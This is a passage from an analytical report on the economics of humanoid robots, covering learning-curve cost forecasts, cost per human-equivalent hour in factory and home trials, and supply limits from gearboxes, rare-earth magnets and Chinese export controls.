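It is less clear whether the average price reached ARK's figure, which would be about $15,000 in 2025 dollars. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn to handle objects, used an arm that cost $30,000 in 2022, including its gripper and controller. That is about twice ARK's figure, but a research arm may be more expensive than average. Unitree sells a small humanoid for about $4,300, but it is not built for factory work. A fair test needs the average price of industrial robots sold in 2025, adjusted for inflation and for changes in what the robots can do.

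Sales are indirect evidence against the forecast. ARK expected cheaper and smarter robots to increase demand sharply, but yearly installations hardly grew between 2021 and 2024. Either prices fell less than ARK expected, or lower prices increased demand less than it expected.

Further learning will lower the cost of robot arms slowly. Companies have made at least the five million now in use, so at the 2025 rate, cumulative production will take more than eight years to double. A 20% learning rate would then cut costs by less than 3% a year. Installation may not get cheaper at the same pace. In *Models Matter*, mounting hardware, safety documents and engineers' time brought the cost of the working system to about $60,000, twice the price of the arm. Atouife and Jenkins argue that such costs depend mostly on local experience, so a country with few robots may not benefit much from what installers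 have learned elsewhere.

### What humanoids cost to make and to buy

When Unitree offered shares to the public in 2026, it had to publish detailed figures for its humanoids. The table shows its production cost per robot sold. This cost includes parts, factory labor and factory overheads, but not research, marketing or administration. The dollar amounts assume seven yuan to the dollar.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Production cost per robot | Gross margin |
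|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 yuan ($85,000) | 73,000 yuan ($10,500) | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 yuan ($37,000) | 80,000 yuan ($11,400) | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan ($24,000) | 61,000 yuan ($8,800) | 63% |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% in two years, but the production cost fell by only 16%. Anyone who estimated a learning rate from these prices would mostly measure the fall in Unitree's profit on each robot. Unitree warns in its prospectus that the 2023 figures are not comparable with later ones, because it sold only five humanoids that year, when they were scarce.

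The change from 2024 to 2025 is more useful. Unitree's total humanoid sales since 2023 rose from 417 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings. The price fell by 11% per doubling and the production cost by 7%.

Even the 7% compares different robots. Those sold in 2023 were full-size H1s, but the medium-sized G1, which Unitree launched in May 2024, soon became its best seller. The G1 costs less to make and sells for less. Unitree attributes the lower average price to the G1, price cuts under growing competition and lower costs, but does not say how much each contributed. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the G1 and 29,900 yuan for the still smaller R1 Air. Buyers paid about twice the G1's starting price for the average humanoid that Unitree sold in 2025, so many must have chosen better-equipped or larger robots.

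The 7% learning rate could also be too low, because Unitree's humanoids share some parts with its robot dogs. Unitree sold 33,294 of the dogs between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If the dogs count as experience too, total sales doubled less than twice in 2025, and the same fall in cost works out at about 13% per doubling.

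Unitree's robot dogs have a slightly longer record. Their production cost fell from about 21,500 yuan in 2023 to 13,100 in 2025. That is about 17% per doubling of cumulative sales, counting from the 2,403 sold in 2022 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*). The average price fell by only 8% per doubling, so in this case Unitree kept part of the savings. The mix of models changed here as well, but the result makes a learning rate of 10% to 20% for humanoids look reasonable, at least for the next few doublings.

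Unitree could cut its prices much further without learning to build robots for less. If it accepted a gross margin of 20% instead of 63%, its average price would fall by more than half, to about 77,000 yuan. Its competitors have less room to cut prices. The prospectus gives four Chinese robot makers an average gross margin of 44% in 2025, and two of them, UBTech and Dobot, were still losing money in 2024, according to Gasgoo. A company that is losing money may sell robots below their total cost to win customers, and a forecaster who treats its prices as costs would then be too optimistic.

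Subsidies can have the same effect, though tax relief doesn't explain Unitree's low prices. The relief saved the company 104 million yuan in 2025, which was 28% of its profit before tax but only about 6% of its revenue. Help for buyers is harder to measure. Government data centers and public laboratories buy humanoids, and their orders could support prices that private employers would not pay.

Companies outside China charge more for robots comparable to Unitree's smaller models, from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. A forecaster can therefore find a starting price almost anywhere between $4,000 and $130,000, so applying a learning rate makes sense only after deciding which robot the forecast is about.

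### From $100,000 to $10,000

In an 80,000 Hours article on how quickly robots could scale up, Benjamin Todd starts from production of about 10,000 humanoids a year at a cost of $100,000 each. A thousandfold rise in yearly production is about ten doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls to about a tenth, or $10,000, which is roughly what it costs to make a car. Todd chose 20% because it is the figure for solar power and lies near the middle of the 5% to 40% range found in other industries.

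Wright's law uses cumulative production, however, and Todd uses yearly production. The shortcut works if production grows at a constant rate. In that case, as Lafond and colleagues show, the total made before this year is

Z = Q ÷ g

where Q is this year's production and g is the yearly growth rate, with 100% written as 1. As long as g stays the same, Z and Q rise by the same factor, and it doesn't matter which one the forecaster uses.

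The shortcut of counting doublings of yearly production instead of cumulative production is inaccurate when the growth rate changes. Suppose companies have made 100,000 humanoids and production jumps from 10,000 to 10 million in a single year. Yearly production has doubled ten times, but cumulative production has risen only about a hundredfold, or 6.7 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost at the end of that year would be about $23,000, not $10,000. A slowdown has the opposite effect. If growth eventually settles at 10% a year after years at 100%, cumulative production doubles about 3.3 more times than yearly production, and the cost ends up at roughly half of what the shortcut gives.

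*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) redoes the estimate using cumulative production. It assumes 100,000 humanoids so far and 16.6 further doublings, to 10 billion, and finds that costs would fall by about 97.5%. Todd's $100,000 robot would then cost about $2,500. With a learning rate of 10%, it would cost $17,000. Switching to cumulative production is worthwhile, but the choice of learning rate again affects the estimate more.

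Todd's starting price is also about four times the average that Unitree's customers paid in 2025. Many of those robots were smaller than the full-size worker Todd describes, so part of the gap comes from size and quality. If some of the gap reflects lower manufacturing costs, Chinese manufacturers have already achieved part of the fall that Todd forecasts, and fewer savings remain.

### How far costs can fall

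No learning rate lasts forever, because a robot can't cost less than the materials and parts in it. These made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, up from 73% in 2024. Factory labor made up only 8%, so eliminating it would directly save little.

The price of metal need not stop costs from falling any time soon, because raw materials such as steel, aluminum and copper made up less than 1% of Unitree's spending on supplies. About half went on mechanical parts, which other companies machine, cast or mold, and most of the rest went on electronic and electrical parts. The makers of these parts can also reduce their costs as they gain experience.

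Todd uses a humanoid's weight to estimate how low its cost could fall. A humanoid needs only about 10% of the materials in a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay difficult to make. By Todd's figures, a car costs about $7 per kilogram to make and a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms. A $1,700 humanoid would therefore cost about $21 per kilogram, three times as much as the car. That is conceivable, but a humanoid has dozens of precise joints, and at that weight today's $35,000 machine would cost more than $400 per kilogram.

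A bigger limit is that many parts are already mature. Other industries buy so many chips, cables and battery cells that a billion humanoids might not double the number ever made. Precision gearboxes are less mature. If each of the five million industrial robots in use has six, and a billion humanoids need 20 to 40 each, the number of gearboxes made would double about ten times, rather than 13.6.

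Suppose that half of the $35,000 goes on mature parts with two doublings of cumulative production left, half goes on new parts with 13.6 left, and both have a learning rate of 20%. The mature half falls from $17,500 to $11,200 and the new half to about $800. The billionth humanoid then costs $12,000, seven times the $1,700 in the first table, and the robot as a whole has a learning rate of less than 8%.

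Makers can avoid some of this by removing mature parts from the design or replacing them with cheaper ones. Unitree cut costs partly by making its own motors and gearboxes. But a forecaster who applies a 20% learning rate to the whole robot needs to explain, part by part, where the savings would come from.

Trade barriers could keep costs higher in some countries. Japan protected its solar market, and from about 2010 prices there stopped following the world average, so *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* leaves Japan out of its forecast. Atouife and Jenkins suggest that Chinese and Western manufacturers of the same new technology could end up on separate learning curves if companies can no longer share knowledge, staff and equipment. If Western governments shut out Chinese humanoids, which make up most of those sold today, Western manufacturers would have far less experience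 to build on, and American and European buyers might wait years longer for the same price.

If a billion humanoids are built, a reasonable central guess for the production cost is around $10,000 each, with a range from a few thousand dollars to perhaps $20,000. Reaching the lower end requires a learning rate near 20% for the whole robot, which humanoid makers have not yet shown, while the upper end requires only about 4%. Whether a robot at any of these prices is worth buying depends on how much work it does in an hour and how long it lasts.

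## Testing whether buyers would gain

An employer gains from a humanoid robot if the robot does an hour's worth of human work for less than a worker or a simpler machine would cost. That depends on the robot's speed and how much supervision it needs, as well as its purchase price. A $20,000 robot that works slowly and needs a person beside it can cost more for the same amount of work than a $70,000 robot that works alone at full speed.

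### Cost per human-equivalent hour

A human-equivalent hour is the robot time needed to do what a person does in one hour. Its cost is

C = (P ÷ (L × H) + M ÷ H + e + c + s) ÷ v

P is the cost of the robot and its installation, L is its service life in years, H is its working hours per year, and M is the yearly maintenance cost. Energy (e), computing (c) and human supervision (s) are costs per robot hour, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person's. The speed should count only finished, acceptable work, so stoppages and mistakes lower it.

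If an employer pays $70,000 for a robot and its installation, and the robot works 4,000 hours a year for five years, the robot costs $3.50 an hour. Maintenance of $3,500 a year adds about $0.88 an hour, and supervision adds $3 if a $30-an-hour technician looks after ten robots. Electricity adds about three cents, assuming the robot's own computer runs its AI. The total is about $7.40 per robot hour. The work a person does in an hour would therefore cost about $15 if the robot works at half human speed, and about $25 if it works at 30% of human speed.

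An employer who pays $30 an hour for a worker, including benefits, would save money at either speed, while one who pays $7 would lose money at both. The break-even speed is the cost of a robot hour divided by the cost of a worker's hour, or 25% of a worker's speed for the first employer and 106% for the second. Wages matter here because most humanoids now go to customers in China, where wages are lower than in the United States. Chinese employers also pay less for robots and technicians, so the example overstates their costs, but a slow robot is still harder to justify there.

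Todd's estimate in the 80,000 Hours article is far lower, at under $1 an hour. It assumes a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years at full human ability, with yearly maintenance at a third of the purchase price and nothing spent on installation or supervision. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Assumptions | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
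|---|---|
| The example above, at half human speed | $14.80 |
| Same, at full human speed | $7.40 |
| Same, without supervision | $4.40 |
| Same, with a $10,000 robot, free installation and $3,300 yearly maintenance | $1.36 |
| Same, but working nonstop for three years | $0.79 |

Working nonstop saves little because Todd's robot wears out sooner, so it works only about 26,000 hours in its life, compared with 20,000 in the example. Supervision makes up a larger share of the cost as robots get cheaper. Adding $3 an hour for supervision to Todd's final figure would raise it almost fivefold. Even a free robot would cost $6 per human-equivalent hour to run if it needed that much supervision and worked at half a human's speed.

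Todd thought computing might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but that better algorithms would make this cost negligible within six years. With that $10 added, the robot in the example would cost $35 per human-equivalent hour at half speed, more than the worker's $30.

The estimate of under $1 is for a robot that can fully replace a worker. It is a reasonable estimate of where costs could end up once such a robot exists. Todd expects lower demand if robots perform badly.

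### Results from workplaces

One of the best-documented trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture during an 11-month pilot, and an ordinary six-axis arm then welded the parts, according to Assembly Magazine. The robots' maker reports in Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The company had three targets:

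- The whole cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- The robot should place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

Figure AI does not report how often its robots met these targets. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the target speed. The robots ran for 1,250 hours. The extra 550 hours may have come from waiting for the production line, working slowly, or stopping. The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure AI redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

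The robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, which would come to about 2,600 hours over a full year. At that rate, the robot in the example would cost almost $10 an hour instead of $7.40.

Public claims also overstated the work the robots were doing. In February 2025 Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" already at work, but BMW told Fortune (2025) that until March a Figure robot at the plant had only practiced outside working hours.

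BMW was satisfied enough to start a second trial. BMW Group (2026) announced that the newer Figure 03 would take unsorted parts from containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that BMW's head of logistics at the plant acknowledged in August that the robots were still slower than people. This admission is more convincing than a robot maker's figure because BMW has little reason to play down its own project.

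The new robot runs for four to five hours, and a second one takes over while it charges, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. If two robots share one station equally, each can work at most about 4,400 hours a year. That is close to the 4,000 hours in the example and about half of what Todd assumes.

Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic bins called totes for the logistics company GXO, probably has the longest record in warehouses. It had moved more than 100,000 totes at a site in Georgia by November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). Agility does not give the robots' speed, their working hours or how often people had to help. A person moving one tote a minute would reach 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, less than a year of full-time work. Digit also did not work with or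 near people when the deployment began, The Robot Report noted, so the site was not yet the kind of shared workplace that a human shape is supposed to suit.

UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, has been more open about speed. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). A person has to change the robot's hand between different tasks. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027, which would bring the example's cost down to about $9. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets thought 80% might be enough, since robots need no breaks or holidays. But the example already includes that advantage, because 4,000 hours is about twice what a full-time employee works.

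Tam said manufacturers are ordering UBTech's robots partly because they fear falling behind competitors. Their orders are therefore weak evidence that the robots save money. Airbus, a customer, described its project as a very early test of the concept. *UBTech*, a comment by the German research institute MERICS, likewise describes the company's partnerships with large firms so far as pilots and concept tests.

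Chinese garment makers are testing a robot from the sewing-technology company Aitu that separates pieces of fabric and lays them out for sewing. It separates the pieces correctly 97% of the time for one product and one type of fabric, and Aitu estimates that it could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive had put its efficiency at only 20% to 30% of a person's, in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). Even if it ran day and night, a robot at 30% would do about 2,600 hours of human work a year, roughly one worker's job. To pay for itself in 18 months, it would have to cost no more than that worker earns in that time, even before maintenance and supervision. That may be possible with a cheap robot, but it leaves little room for breakdowns.

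The strongest Chinese results come from another robot, the G2. Xinhua reports that it cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9 on a line that makes seat-belt parts. The G2's maker says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer.

Figure AI's newest robot also came close to human speed at one simple task. In May 2026 the company had it compete with an intern for ten hours at placing packages on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. The intern handled 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, according to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026). Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that during a livestream of the same kind of work, the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and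 one that the robot had knocked off the belt. She also pointed out that the task was only a small part of sorting parcels.

The table applies the example's $7.40 per robot hour to these speeds, although the robots differ in price.

| Robot and task | Speed relative to a person | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Who gave the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu's robot, handling fabric | 20–30% | $25–$37 | Maker |
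| Walker S2, stacking boxes and checking quality | 30–50% | $15–$25 | Maker |
| Figure 03, arranging car parts | Below 100% | Above $7.40 | BMW |
| Figure 03, turning packages | 99% | $7.50 | Maker |
| G2, tapping holes | Up to 140% | $5.30 | Xinhua |

The humanoid robots are fastest at jobs where they stand in one place and repeat one motion on similar objects. Those are also the jobs a robot arm can do most easily.

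### Reliability, learning and touch

A shift without an error does not rule out frequent failures. If a robot fails at a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,283 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.13%, or one failure every 760 tasks. At the G2's pace, that would be one every two hours and 40 minutes. One technician could probably handle ten robots failing that often, but could not leave them unattended overnight.

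At Aitu's 97% success rate, a robot that handled 200 pieces an hour would fail six times an hour. The cost of these failures depends on how long each one takes to fix and whether someone is already nearby. If a worker has to stand next to the robot, that worker could do the job instead.

Unfamiliar objects and places are a bigger problem. On 50 simulated tasks, FastWAM, a widely used model that learns from recorded demonstrations, succeeded 77.8% of the time in scenes like those it had trained on (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*). When the simulator randomly varied the scenes, its success rate fell to 1.9%. A factory can avoid some of this variation by keeping the lighting and the position of every part constant, as it would for a robot arm.

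Fang and colleagues then tried a different method. A general AI model, similar to those behind chatbots, works from one demonstration and writes notes on the steps and the purpose of each object. It practices in the simulator, revises the notes after failures, and then uses the finished notes in new scenes. This method succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best conventional model, which had trained on 50 demonstrations per task. Varying the scenes made almost no difference. The notes also worked on a real two-armed robot after some adaptation.

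This is good evidence that robots can cope with new surroundings much better than most robots now in factories do. It also supports the argument that progress in general AI will carry over to robots. But the method still fails about one time in six, whereas Figure AI's target at BMW was less than one failure in a hundred. Switching from a lightweight AI model to a much stronger one cut the failure rate only from about 22% to 17%, so better general models may not be enough on their own. The method also has to run a large model while the robot works, so computing costs might not vanish as soon as Todd expects.

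Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, thinks today's humanoids will not learn to use their hands well. Companies hope to teach robots from videos of people at work, but Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people depend on to notice when something slips or bends. Nobody has a collection of touch data comparable to the text and images that made other AI systems successful. Brooks expects the robots called humanoids will eventually have wheels and specialized grippers. He has an interest in that outcome because he also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

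One reply to Brooks is that makers are adding touch sensors. Figure 03 has them in its hands, along with cameras in its palms, according to BMW Group. But the robot still has to learn what the sensors' signals mean, so adding them is not enough to meet his objection. A better reply is that many jobs need little touch. The robots in the experiments by Fang and colleagues relied on cameras and on readings from their own joints and grippers, without a humanlike sense of touch. That may be enough for boxes and car parts, but it is less likely to be enough for fabric, which deforms if gripped too hard and slips if gripped too lightly, or for screws. A mechanic can feel when a thread is misaligned and adjust the angle, and some people in the Chinese industry treat tightening screws as a test of whether a humanoid is ready for real work, 潮新闻 reports.

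Brad Porter, a former head of robotics at Amazon, made a related objection in Fortune (2024), that robots have no store of data comparable to the decades of internet text available to language models. Chinese companies and local governments are trying to create one. A training center in the manufacturing city of Cixi has 40 robots and expects to produce more than 90 hours of useful practice a day, according to Xinhua. That is only a little over two hours per robot. But if learning from a single demonstration works as well in factories as in simulation, robots may need much less data than Porter assumed.

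### The rival purchase

A humanoid that costs less than a worker may still be a poor purchase if another machine costs even less. Carscoops reports that Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler automation can do many repetitive factory jobs more cheaply.

The arm in *Models Matter*, which cost about $60,000 to buy and install, gives a rough comparison with a humanoid. If it lasts ten years and needs $3,000 of maintenance a year, it costs $9,000 a year whether or not there is work for it. Suppose it works at human speed and needs almost no supervision. For a job that would take a person 4,000 hours a year, the arm costs $2.25 an hour, far less than the $15 for a humanoid at half speed. For a job that would take 300 hours, the arm costs $30 an hour. The two machines cost the same at 600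 hours a year.

The humanoid is therefore the better choice for small jobs, if it can do several of them. At half speed, a humanoid that runs for 4,000 hours does 2,000 hours of human work, so it would need at least four jobs of under 600 hours to stay busy. If it can do only one, most of its cost is wasted, and it competes with a robot arm at the kind of work arms do best. It also loses part of its advantage if a person has to change its hands between jobs. The need to combine several small jobs is the main economic reason general ability matters so much.

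Robots also don't need legs in many workplaces. BMW's Leipzig plant is testing AEON, a robot with a human-like upper body that moves on wheels and can carry different tools and grippers, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk, and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, doubts that factory robots need legs. Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, but factory and warehouse floors are mostly flat.

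Specialized machines can also be much faster. A parcel company wanted one that could handle about 2,000 packages an hour at peak, according to *Autonomous Package Induction for a Global Parcel Carrier*, a page by Dexterity, which supplied the machine. Figure's robot averaged 1,273 an hour in its contest with the intern. The tasks were not identical, and the parcel company's figure was a requirement rather than a measured result, but it suggests that matching a person's speed may not be enough to win such a customer.

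Amazon has probably had more opportunity than any other company to compare the options. It had more than a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, and a year earlier it still hadn't decided whether to use humanoids in the long term. But specialized machines can also fail. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a multi-armed sorting robot, in October 2025 and dropped it within months. People who knew the project blamed high manufacturing costs and the difficulty of mounting the machine on the ceiling, according to TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*. A humanoid that walks to its place and starts work would avoid the mounting problem.

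Consultants disagree on how much of this advantage buyers would get in practice. Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks at or below the cost of human labor within five years, partly because they fit into existing buildings without extensive changes. Forrester finds that most companies have to redesign their workflow, add infrastructure and train staff, and that these costs often outweigh the short-term benefits once a company expands beyond a pilot. Current trials fit Forrester's account better, and even Bain thinks it is too soon for most companies to invest heavily.

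A shortage of workers can change the comparison. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that garment factories cannot recruit or keep enough people. If a factory can't fill its orders, an hour of robot work is worth the profit on the extra clothes. That profit may exceed a worker's wage, so even a slow robot can be a good purchase. But the factory could also raise wages, buy simpler machines or move, so a shortage supports demand for automation in general more strongly than demand for humanoids.

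### Homes

At home, speed matters less and price matters more. Suppose a family has two hours of chores a day, or 730 hours a year. A robot working at half human speed would need four hours a day, which is fine if nobody is waiting. If the robot costs $10,000, lasts five years and needs $1,000 of maintenance a year, the family pays $3,000 a year, or about $4 per hour of chores. If it costs $70,000 and needs $3,500 of maintenance a year, the family pays about $24 per hour of chores. A household robot is idle most of the day, so its owner cannot spread the price over 4,000 hours of work.

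An hourly wage is also a poor guide to what families would pay. Most people do their own chores without pay, and many would rather keep doing them than spend $250 a month. Others, such as people with disabilities who need help several times a day, might pay far more.

Even a little human help would change the result. A remote operator who took over for half an hour a day at $20 an hour would add $3,650 a year, more than doubling the cost of the cheaper robot. Remote operation would also let a stranger see inside the home through the robot's cameras, which some families would refuse at any price.

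Homes are also harder than factories for a robot to work in. Each has different rooms and belongings, and the owner will not rearrange them to suit the robot, as a factory would. A robot that handled 200 objects a day with 99% success would make two mistakes daily, with no technician to correct them and perhaps a child or a pet nearby. A dropped part in a factory usually costs little, but a family may not tolerate a broken heirloom or a pan left on the stove.

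The limited experience so far is not encouraging. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) describes a Beijing cleaning service that sends a robot along with a human cleaner. The robot has arms and hands and can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change garbage bags. Yang Ning, a customer, was amazed to see it sort shoes but found it inefficient and too big for a small home. The robot therefore adds to the cost of a cleaner instead of replacing the cleaner. The founder of the humanoid maker Matrix Robotics nevertheless sees a very large market in China's hundreds of millions of homes.

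Renting may be a more realistic start than ownership, because a robot that visits several homes a day could work many more hours. Renting would also reduce the number of robots needed. If each robot served five households, the almost two billion that Bank of America expects in homes could serve almost ten billion households, several times as many as exist. The bank's forecast can therefore come true only if most families want and can afford their own robot.

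## Testing the supply of factories and parts

If employers and families decide that humanoids are worth the price, makers still have to build them. A robot needs all of its main parts, so the scarcest part limits how many robots the world can make. To find that limit, list the parts in one robot, divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number one robot needs, and take the smallest result:

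Most robots per year = smallest value of (Sᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Sᵢ is the yearly output of part i, and nᵢ is how many of that part go into one robot.

### Reducers, screws and motors

The scarcest part in a humanoid is the reducer, a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute with almost 100 times the turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

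Denain and Rivière listed the parts of a fairly basic humanoid. The robot has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Denain and Rivière's totals imply that it also has 12 strain wave gears, which are compact enough for wrists. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times as many as were made in 2025. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number of robots.

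The last column shows how much the output of each part would have to grow to supply 100 million humanoids a year, enough to keep a billion in use if each lasts ten years.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's world output | Growth needed for 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 200-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 100-fold |
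| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 80-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 80-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 67-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 40-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 27-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 22-fold |

A roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, which can bend a knee or an ankle much as a muscle does. Threaded rollers around the screw spread the load. In a servo motor, a control circuit constantly checks and corrects the motor's position. Encoders measure the angle of a joint, and torque sensors measure the turning force on it.

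More reducers alone would not be enough, since the supply of every part in the table would have to grow at least 22-fold. Other parts, such as cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring, are not close to being a constraint. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that manufacturers already make.

These limits are rough. They assume humanoids get the whole supply, but factories install about 600,000 robot arms a year. At six reducers per arm, those use 3.6 million of the 17 million reducers made. On the other hand, public data on motors, screws and sensors are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated the output of those parts.

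Reducer output can also grow quickly. Reducers only need to be accurate to micrometers, rather than nanometers like computer chips, and don't require a clean room. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. They also work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs faster. Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible if demand for robots jumped.

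Suppose that reducer output quadruples by 2030, then doubles every two years, and that all of it goes to humanoids. By the end of 2036, makers would have had enough reducers for about 50 million humanoids, a twentieth of the billion that Musk expects by then. They would have had enough for a billion by around 2045. The supply of reducers is therefore a strong argument against Musk's dates but a weak one against Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050. But doubling every two years means growing 41% a year for 15 years, and the stock of industrial robots grew that fast for only about ten years.

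Very dexterous hands, which the parts list above does not include, would make the shortage worse. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the units that move joints, in each hand. If most makers followed Tesla, each robot might need three or more times as many reducers. In the worst case, each of the 100 actuators in a robot's two hands would need its own strain wave gear. A robot would then use 112 of these gears, and today's output would be enough for only about 107,000 robots a year. Makers might find simpler gears for fingers, but finger gears are so small that existing suppliers may not be equipped to make enough of them.

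Denain and Rivière doubt that hands will be a serious obstacle in the next few years. Much warehouse work does not require full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. This gives less support to a forecast of a billion humanoids, because a humanoid with simple grippers has to compete with cheaper arms and wheeled robots. But if reducer output doubled every two years, tripling the number of reducers in each robot would delay the billionth humanoid by only about three years.

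### Rare-earth magnets

Most of a humanoid's motors contain magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest kind on the market. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another.

Adamas Intelligence expects an advanced humanoid to contain about 4 kg of these magnets (*Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*). Argus estimates 2 to 4 kg (*China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*), and SMM estimates 2.55 kg (*March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*). All three firms sell research on metals. By comparison, an electric car's motor needs 2 to 4 kg, according to *Rare Earth Elements* from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

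Argus' *China's rare earth sector faces tough 2025* reports that China was on course to make about 300,000 tonnes of the magnets in 2024. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that China makes 94% of the world's sintered magnets, the main high-performance type, so world output is probably around 320,000 tonnes. At 4 kg per humanoid, that would be enough for 80 million humanoids a year, or 160 times as many as today's supply of reducers allows.

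Making 100 million humanoids a year would require 400,000 tonnes of magnets on top of those used in cars, wind turbines and appliances, so total output would have to rise by about 125%. In an IEA scenario based on existing and planned policies, total demand for the rare earths in magnets grows by just over 90% between 2024 and 2050. An increase of 125% over 25 years is large but far from impossible, since demand for these metals has doubled since 2015.

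Supplying ten billion humanoids would be far harder. In *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, Adamas Intelligence calculated in late 2024 that they would take 186 years of the world's magnet production, 14 years of its lithium and 4 years of its copper. With 4 kg of magnets per robot and this report's higher estimate of magnet output, the magnets would still take 125 years. Adamas saw no realistic way to reach 10 billion by 2040.

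The amount of magnet material in each robot could also change. Adamas expects the number of motors in an average humanoid to rise from about 36 toward 78, its count of the joints in a human body. Robots could need less magnet material if they used motors without permanent magnets, as some electric cars already do. These cars typically need bigger batteries for the same performance, according to S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026). Extra weight would be a greater drawback in a robot that carries its motors in its limbs.

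### China's export controls

Losing access to Chinese magnets is a greater risk for robot makers outside China than a worldwide shortage. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. The IEA reports that exports fell sharply in April and May and that some carmakers had to stop production temporarily. Officials later granted licenses and exports recovered, but magnets from outside China still cost much more.

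In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths and required licenses even for foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths. After talks with the United States, China suspended these controls for a year, and on November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. If the October rules took effect, an American company that put Chinese magnets in its robots might need China's permission to sell them abroad.

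These controls would do little to limit how many humanoids the world makes as long as most come from China, because a robot maker there needs no export license to buy magnets. They are a much bigger problem for Tesla and other Western makers. IEA expects existing magnet plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, to meet well below 20% of demand outside China in 2035. New plants would help. S&P Global reports that the company USA Rare Earth plans to be able to make 6,400 tonnes of magnets a year in South Carolina by 2028. That would be enough for 1.6 million humanoids a year, but carmakers and arms manufacturers will want those magnets too.

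### Factories and the range for 2030

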